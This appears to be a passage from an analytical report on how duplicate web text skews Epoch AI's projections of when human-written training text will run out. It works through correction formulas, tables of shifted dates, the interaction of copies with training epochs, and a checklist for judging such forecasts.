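Most of the raw stock is too low in quality to train on. Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web data, but they apply this share to the 510 trillion tokens, which still include duplicates.

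If a raw stock of 100 trillion tokens includes 30 trillion tokens of surplus copies, and 40% of the remaining text is good enough, the usable stock is 28 trillion tokens. Taking 40% of the raw total instead gives 40 trillion. The upper end of the range is therefore too high by an amount that depends on how many copies the index contains.

According to a footnote, the 10% at the lower end is a share of the original crawl, so it probably already reflects the removal of duplicates, and a further correction would subtract them twice. The figure may even be too low to apply to an index. If the original crawl combined several snapshots, much of the discarded text came from repeat visits to the same pages, which an index doesn't contain. Applying a single correction to the whole range would therefore be wrong.

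Common Crawl offers a rough check. About 45% of its pages are in English, so by Epoch's method it should have some 59 trillion tokens of raw English text. Su and colleagues ended up with 4.4 trillion, or 7.5%, after filtering and global deduplication. That is below the 10% to 40% range, even though their filters were meant to keep more text than usual. Much of the shortfall must come from the assumed 7,000 bytes per page, since extracting the main text removes a large part of each page before any filtering or deduplication. The check therefore can't separate an error in the quality share from one in the page length, but it suggests that their product is too high, at least for English pages in Common Crawl.

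The last step allows for several epochs. Epoch AI says in its summary of the paper that this raised the estimate by a factor of two to five, and the model caps the factor at five. A short calculation approximately reproduces the published total. The middle of the quality range on a logarithmic scale is 20%, which leaves about 100 trillion tokens, and multiplying by three gives 300 trillion.

Any copies still in the stock are multiplied too. A model that trains five times on each of two copies of a page has trained on the same text ten times, but the calculation counts two texts used five times each. This slightly overstates what the copies contribute.

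Duplicates had little to do with the difference between the 2022 and 2024 forecasts. The 2022 estimate of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens, largely from books, scientific papers and code. Epoch attributes a fivefold increase to evidence that training on carefully filtered web text can produce better models than training on such collections, and most of the rest to training on the same data for multiple epochs. Both changes were far larger than any plausible correction for duplicates in an index. The forecast is also more sensitive to duplicates now because it relies mainly on web pages instead of books and papers.

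### One total with several descriptions

Epoch AI later used nearly the same total in a report on whether AI training can keep growing until 2030, but described it differently. In the data section, Epoch writes that the indexed web contains around 500 trillion tokens "after deduplication", and in the summary it writes "500T words of unique text". At 0.8 words per token, 500 trillion words would be 625 trillion tokens, so at least one of the units must be wrong.

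The report doesn't describe any deduplication that would have reduced 510 trillion raw tokens to 500 trillion unique ones. According to a footnote, the estimate allows for five epochs and a fivefold loss to quality filtering, which cancel out. If that loss includes the removal of duplicates, 500 trillion could be a fair figure for the effective stock, but it would represent about 100 trillion distinct tokens, each read five times.

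Someone who reuses the figure of 500 trillion tokens, thinking that duplicates have already been removed, won't correct for copies and may multiply by the number of epochs a second time.

The same report also risks the opposite error, subtracting duplicates twice. Its illustration of a very high estimate starts with two quadrillion tokens of text, adds images and video, and removes 80% for quality, citing as support that FineWeb discarded about 85% of its tokens. Some of those discarded tokens were duplicates within a snapshot, so if the starting total had already been free of copies, the 80% cut would subtract them again. The illustration then assumes ten epochs and arrives at about 20 quadrillion effective tokens. Its assumptions are so broad that any double subtraction makes no practical difference.

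Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, puts the stock of public human text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, the same as the 90% interval for the effective stock in the 2024 forecast. Its discussion of the stock doesn't mention duplicates. The report concludes that the largest training runs could use all of this text before 2030, especially if developers train models on more text than is optimal for their size.

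### Where Epoch does allow for repetition

Epoch's researchers have corrected for repetition in several other kinds of data, as the table shows.

| Material | Estimate | Allowance for repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 2022 version | Counts about a quarter of each repository, since the rest is stored history |
| Photos on social media | 2022 version | Divides the number of shared photos by 5 to 15 |
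| Common Crawl text | 2022 version | Counts half of each snapshot as new |
| Email | 2024 version | Counts 10% of messages as unique |
| Indexed web pages | 2024 version | None beyond the count of "unique" pages |
| Genetic data | 2030 scaling report | Reduces petabytes of sequences to tens of trillions of tokens, because human genomes differ by at most 0.4% |

Correcting for duplicates changes the estimate for email more than for any other kind of text. People receive around 100 trillion emails a year, most of them probably advertisements, newsletters and other mass mailings. Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% are unique and contain 50 words each, which gives 625 trillion tokens a year. Counting every email would give 6,250 trillion, over ten times the indexed web. The main forecast excludes email because it is private.

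Educating Silicon makes a similar estimate but removes more. It starts with about 350 billion emails a day, discards 85% as spam, and then removes three quarters of the rest because a message with several recipients is counted once for each of them. It reports 11 billion unique emails a day, about 3% of the original total, although the steps as described would leave 13 billion. The two corrections differ by a factor of about three, and neither is based on comparing the text of actual emails.

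For web pages, by contrast, researchers have measured duplication many times, but Epoch's estimate leaves it out. One reason may be that Villalobos and colleagues thought the word "unique" and the quality share already accounted for it. The 10% figure shows that this would be partly right.

### Counts from outside Epoch

Educating Silicon deals with duplicates more openly than any of Epoch's reports. It estimates useful text source by source and often explains how it handles overlap. Its estimate of 21 trillion tokens for books is based on the number of distinct titles, about 180 million. It lists the Library of Congress only for comparison, since Google has already scanned most of the same books. For Weibo, a Chinese social network, it cites a study in which users posted 1.2 times a day, or 0.85 times without reposts. Its total of 38 trillion tokens fits the lower rate.

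The blog treats web text less consistently. It counts FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens as the useful English text in Common Crawl because developers train on that amount, but cautions that the 3 to 4 trillion tokens left after full deduplication are more comparable to the other figures on its list.

The repeats in FineWeb also affect the estimate for other languages. English makes up 45% of Common Crawl, so the blog estimates that other languages should supply another 18 trillion tokens of similar quality. This figure is FineWeb's total multiplied by 55/45, which assumes that text in other languages is repeated at the same rate.

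The blog's guess for English web pages outside Common Crawl is 30 to 75 trillion tokens. The author calls the reasoning behind this "extremely crude" and asks readers for a better number. The range is exactly two to five times FineWeb's 15 trillion, so the author may have scaled up that figure as well. If so, the final estimate of 60 to 160 trillion tokens for all high-quality web text counts many pages several times.

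Some evidence suggests that distinct text is plentiful outside Common Crawl. After removing near-duplicates from the pages it collected for Beam, Reflection had 52.7 trillion tokens left, not counting languages other than English. This pool includes code and material from commercial suppliers, and the filters used for FineWeb might reject much of it. The pool is still about twelve times the 4.4 trillion tokens that Su and colleagues found in English Common Crawl, so it is hard to believe that only a few trillion tokens of English text remain.

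*Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that 100 trillion tokens of natural text are worth keeping and that developers train on them 20 times, for a total of two quadrillion tokens. The post doesn't say whether the 100 trillion includes duplicates. If each text appeared three times on average, 20 epochs would mean training on each text an average of 60 times, which is about the point where the post says more repetition starts to make a model worse.

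The post also suggests that training on the best 50 trillion tokens five times may be better than training on 250 trillion once. It relies on an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues in which training twice on the better half of a dataset gave better results than training once on all of it. But filtering for quality raises the share of duplicates. Unless developers remove the duplicates first, five passes over the selected text could include the most widely copied pages hundreds of times.

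### Copies in the training datasets

A forecast of when text will run out compares the stock with the amount that developers use, and both can contain copies. Suppose the stock is 500 trillion tokens, the largest dataset is 50 trillion, and half of each consists of copies. Removing the copies leaves a stock of 250 trillion and a dataset of 25 trillion. The ratio is still ten to one, so the forecast doesn't change. If only the stock contains copies, removing them lowers the ratio to five to one, and the text runs out sooner.

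Some developers publish the size of their recent training datasets, but usually not the number of distinct tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In 2025, Alibaba disclosed 36 trillion for Qwen 3, and Meta disclosed 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. These totals fit the growth rate of 2.7 times a year that Epoch AI reports for language datasets. In the 2022 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues defined dataset size as the number of unique datapoints, but published totals may not follow that definition. For example, a developer who trained on FineWeb could report its full size, including repeats.

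Published totals can also include synthetic text, which doesn't come from the human stock. The dataset by Su and colleagues has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic, so counting them all would overstate the use of human text by 43%. *AI in 2030* predicts that this problem will grow, because training for reasoning needs little human text and generates a lot of synthetic text. It estimates that OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year.

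The published range in Epoch's forecast combines two methods. One extrapolates from past datasets, and the other projects how much computing power developers will have and calculates the best amount of text for it, at about 20 tokens per model parameter. That ratio comes from experiments in which nearly all the text was new to the model, so the second method projects demand for distinct tokens, and copies in the stock bring forward the date when text runs out. Correcting only the stock for duplicates would therefore be right for the second method but could overcorrect the first.

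The projected date when text runs out also depends on how much of it developers use to train each model. Epoch AI estimates that the stock would last until 2027 if developers used five times the optimal amount of text for a model's size, and only until 2025 if they used a hundred times the optimal amount. The largest Llama 3 model at the time, with 70 billion parameters, used about ten times the optimal amount. Developers do this because a smaller model trained on more text needs less computing power each time someone uses it. They may well repeat text to reach such totals, and a forecast that counts every repeated token as additional text used from the stock would then put the date too early.

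## Correcting a projection for duplicates

If 30% of the tokens in the best-known estimate of the web's text are redundant, human text will run out about five months earlier than forecast, and if half are redundant, more than nine months earlier. These results and the corrected dates and tables below are this report's own calculations, not published forecasts. They use inputs from Villalobos and colleagues, who estimate a raw stock of 510 trillion tokens and training datasets that grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude (2.4 times) a year.

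### The basic correction

Datasets of size D grow to D × 10^(0.38t) after t years, so they reach a stock of size S after log10(S/D) ÷ 0.38 years. If a share d of the stock is redundant, they only have to reach (1 − d) × S. The date when text runs out therefore moves earlier by

log10(1/(1 − d)) ÷ 0.38 years

With d = 30%, the stock falls to 357 trillion tokens and the date moves 0.41 years earlier (0.155 ÷ 0.38). Because neither S nor D appears in the formula, the shift is the same for the raw stock and for the effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, as long as the allowances for quality and epochs don't change.

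Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the largest datasets contained around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. If datasets grow at the central rate from the middle of that year, they reach 300 trillion tokens in May 2028, which agrees with the published median of 2028. The table shows how far duplicates would move that date. It includes growth rates of 0.27 and 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, which are the ends of the 95% interval, and the rate on Epoch AI's data trends page, which is 0.57 orders of magnitude (3.7 times) a year.

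| Redundant share of the stock | Tokens left | Date at 0.38 a year | Years earlier at 0.27 | At 0.38 | At 0.48 | At 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 510 trillion | May 2028 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 459 trillion | April 2028 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 357 trillion | December 2027 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 255 trillion | August 2027 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 128 trillion | October 2026 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

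The months are included to show the differences, but no forecast of this kind is that precise. Faster dataset growth makes every correction smaller, because datasets would have used up the missing text in less time.

The table leaves out growth in the stock, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate at 0% to 10% a year. At 10%, the size of datasets relative to the stock grows by only 0.34 orders of magnitude a year, so correcting for a redundant share of 30% shifts the projected date by 0.46 years. The correction would also be larger for a date after 2030, when they expect limits on computing power to slow the growth of datasets.

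### How much the correction matters

The 95% interval for the raw stock runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens, a 16-fold range that takes 3.2 years to cross at the central growth rate. If 30% of the tokens are redundant, the projected date moves by about 0.4 years, an eighth of that time. If 50% are redundant, it moves by about 0.8 years, or a quarter.

Other assumptions matter as much as duplicates or more. Developers who overtrain a model by using five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter need √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same computing power. This brings the projected date forward by 0.9 years, as much as a redundant share of 55% would. The mix of languages could have the opposite effect. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but one estimate for the whole web is 20%. If Common Crawl overrepresents English to that extent, the stock could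 be 2.25 times as large, which would delay the date by 0.9 years.

In Epoch AI's list of models, Qwen3 has 36 trillion training tokens in April 2025, well above the trend projected from 10 trillion in 2024. Starting from Qwen3 with the same growth rate moves the projected date from May 2028 to September 2027, a bigger change than correcting for a 30% redundant share.

Correcting a projection for duplicates should move its central date earlier and leave the stated uncertainty almost unchanged. Removing duplicates can only shrink the estimated stock, so a forecast that ignores them gives a date that is too late. Suppose the redundant share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, this uncertainty is independent of the others, and all of them are roughly log-normal. Including it then moves the middle of the interval about 0.4 years earlier but widens the interval only from 3.2 to 3.3 years.

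The same correction reduces the number of training operations the text can support by a larger percentage than it reduces the text itself. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the stock is enough to train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The optimal amount of text for a training run grows with the square root of the number of operations, so 30% less text supports a run with 49% as many operations.

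### Choosing a share for an index

The 83% reduction that El-Kishky and colleagues measured in Common Crawl does not apply to the stock of 510 trillion tokens. They removed repeat visits to the same address, but the stock comes from an estimate of Google's index, which lists each address once.

Subtracting 83% would leave 87 trillion tokens for the whole indexed web, less than the 130 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for Common Crawl alone. It would also move the projected date for running out of training data two years earlier without good reason.

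Searches within a single snapshot are a better guide. Olmo 3's developers removed 24% of pages as exact copies this way. Penedo and colleagues searched each snapshot for near-duplicates and cut their English text by 44%, from 36 trillion to 20 trillion tokens. Their method accepts loose matches and long chains, so some of the text removed was probably distinct. Google also merges some copies before they reach its index. A duplicate share of 30% is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the index, and 50% is a high one. A share of 75% is hard to justify without counting repeat visits.

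These searches leave repeated passages in place. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* reports that keeping one copy of each passage removed 21% of the tokens left in FineWeb-Edu after page deduplication. That figure is probably a little high, because the method treated passages as identical if they differed only in numbers such as dates or prices.

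The share of tokens left after successive deduplication steps is the product of the shares each step keeps. If 30% of the stock is redundant pages and 21% of the rest is redundant passages, 0.70 × 0.79 = 55% of the tokens remain. The other 45% are redundant, which shifts the projection by 0.7 years. But FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational pages, and nobody has measured repeated passages across Google's index.

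### Copies in the training datasets

So far the calculation assumes that training datasets contain only distinct text. If a share d_D of the datasets and a share d_S of the stock are redundant, the distinct text in the datasets has to catch up with the distinct text in the stock. The date then moves earlier by

log10((1 − d_D)/(1 − d_S)) ÷ 0.38 years

A negative result means that it moves later.

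| Redundant share of datasets | Stock 0% redundant | Stock 30% redundant | Stock 50% redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no change | 0.4 years earlier | 0.8 years earlier |
| 30% | 0.4 years later | no change | 0.4 years earlier |
| 50% | 0.8 years later | 0.4 years later | no change |
| 75% | 1.6 years later | 1.2 years later | 0.8 years later |

Published corpora cover this whole range. Lee and colleagues found that 0.39% of the documents in Wiki-40B, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had a near-duplicate. *What's In My Big Data?* counted 139 million documents in The Pile that had an identical copy. These formed 64.6 million clusters, so 74 million documents were surplus. Su and colleagues estimate that 74% of the tokens in DCLM-baseline are redundant, and that their own 4.4 trillion tokens of human text contain almost no near-duplicate pages. If the largest commercial datasets resembled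 DCLM-baseline, correcting both the dataset sizes and the stock for duplicates would delay the projected date by over a year, even if 30% of the stock were redundant.

The records behind the historical trend don't show which case applies. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes Epoch's series, defines each value as the number of unique data points used to train a model. Villalobos and colleagues count the tokens in a dataset once even if the model reads them for several epochs, but they count a page twice if the dataset contains two copies of it.

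Some totals probably include other repetition. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from August 2025, although no other model on the list exceeds 36 trillion. These tokens were probably not all distinct human text. Su and colleagues trained one model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 7.2 trillion came from a dataset with only 4.4 trillion distinct human tokens. Recording 15 trillion as the size of the model's dataset would overstate how much of the stock the model used.

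A constant share of copies lowers the historical trend without changing its growth rate, but a rising share makes distinct text grow more slowly than the published totals. At 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, datasets grow 79-fold in five years. If their redundant share rose from 3%, about the level in C4, to 74% in that time, their distinct text would grow only 21-fold, or 0.27 orders of magnitude a year. This is only an illustration, because two open corpora are poor evidence about the whole industry. But 0.27 is the lower end of the published interval for growth, and at that rate the remaining text would last considerably longer than at 0.38.

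The other half of the forecast derives the demand for distinct text from computing power, so only the stock needs correcting there. If 30% of both the stock and the datasets is redundant, the date from the historical trend does not change, and the date from computing power moves 0.4 years earlier. Because Villalobos and colleagues give the two methods equal weight, the combined date should move roughly 0.2 years earlier.

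### Copies and epochs

Training a model on a second copy of a page is in effect a second epoch on that page. If developers plan to train for several epochs anyway, duplicates reduce the useful training data by less than their share of the stock.

Suppose that a stock of one unit is 30% redundant, with the copies spread evenly over all texts. Four passes over it cover four units of tokens but read each distinct text 4 ÷ 0.7, or 5.7 times on average. By the 2023 formula for repeated data, with its constant of 15.4, this is worth

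0.7 × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−4.71/15.4))) = 3.54 units

of fresh text. If the whole stock were unique, four passes would be worth 3.73 units. The copies therefore reduce the value by only 5%, which moves the date by about three weeks. But if developers first remove the copies and then make four passes over what is left, they get 0.7 × 3.73, or 2.61 units.

| Redundant share | Four passes, copies included | Loss compared with unique text | Four passes after deduplication |
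|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.73 | none | 3.73 |
| 30% | 3.54 | 5% | 2.61 |
| 50% | 3.31 | 11% | 1.86 |
| 75% | 2.65 | 29% | 0.93 |

The last column is lower because the model reads fewer tokens. If it read the deduplicated text 5.7 times instead of four, it would get the same 3.54 units. A forecast should therefore use the small loss if it fixes the total number of tokens read, and subtract the full redundant share if it fixes the number of passes over distinct text. Multiplying a stock that still contains copies by the value of four passes is wrong in both cases, though with 30% duplicates the error is small when the total number of tokens is fixed.

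The size of the loss depends on the formula's constant. With the constant of 7.8 that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to FineWeb under ordinary settings, 30% redundancy reduces the value of four passes by 9%. With 2.9, from the fit that discounts only repeated tokens, the reduction is 19%.

The harm from repeated text also depends on how the copies are distributed. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same repeated text in different orders. Showing each part of the data several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with showing it once per epoch. Shuffling the parts within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01. Developers who mix their snapshots thoroughly should avoid most of this harm, because copies of a page will rarely be close together.

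Repeating some kinds of text also does more harm than repeating others. When Chai and Xiong trained small models on separate sources for up to 16 epochs, the loss on code ended 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not started to rise. Loss generally rose faster on sources with more predictable text. Boilerplate and template pages are predictable and heavily copied, so repeating them is probably worth less than the formula implies.

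Real copies are also spread very unevenly. In experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues, the worst patterns of repetition raised the loss by only 1% to 4%. Because loss falls slowly as computing power grows, even this increase was equivalent to their largest model losing a third of its computing power. The 5% is therefore a lower limit for a stock with a few enormous clusters. Removing those clusters and leaving the small ones would make 5% a much better approximation.

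### Copies that a quality filter has already removed

A forecast can also subtract the same copies twice, once as duplicates and again as low-quality text. Villalobos and colleagues use a quality range of 10% to 40%, and the 10% figure probably already reflects the removal of duplicates.

If the 40% at the upper end of the range describes deduplicated text, it needs a correction. With a redundant share of 30%, it becomes 28% of the raw stock, so the range changes from 10–40% to 10–28%. The range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale falls from 20% to 16.7%. This moves the projected date 0.2 years earlier, half as much as if both ends of the range were reduced by 30%.

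Multiplying the share of good pages by the share of non-redundant pages also assumes that good and bad pages have equally many copies. Fang and colleagues found that good pages tend to have more. Suppose that a collection of 100 equally long pages consists of 60 bad pages without copies and 20 good texts that appear twice each. Then 20% of the pages are redundant and 40% are good. Multiplying 100 by 0.8 and 0.4 gives 32 distinct good texts, but there are only 20.

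In this example, the error makes the stock look 60% larger than it is, which adds 0.5 years to the projection. Putting the same collection through both steps and using only the final total avoids the error. When that isn't possible, the redundant share should at least come from text that has passed a similar filter, in a collection with no more repeat visits than the stock has.

### Checklist for judging a projection

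1. Find out whether the raw total counts visits, addresses or distinct texts. Subtract repeat visits only from a count of visits.
2. Look for a redundant share in tokens, measured on a collection like the one behind the total. A share from pooled snapshots doesn't fit an index.
3. Check what the search engine, the crawler or the makers of the corpus had already removed.
4. Trace the quality share to its source. If it is a share of the original crawl, it may already include deduplication.
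5. Check how the projection estimates demand. Published dataset sizes may contain copies, later epochs or synthetic text, whereas demand derived from computing power usually means distinct text.
6. Work out how many times the model would read each distinct text, including copies, and apply the allowance for epochs only once.
7. Convert the correction into years at the projection's own growth rate, and compare it with the uncertainty in the stock.
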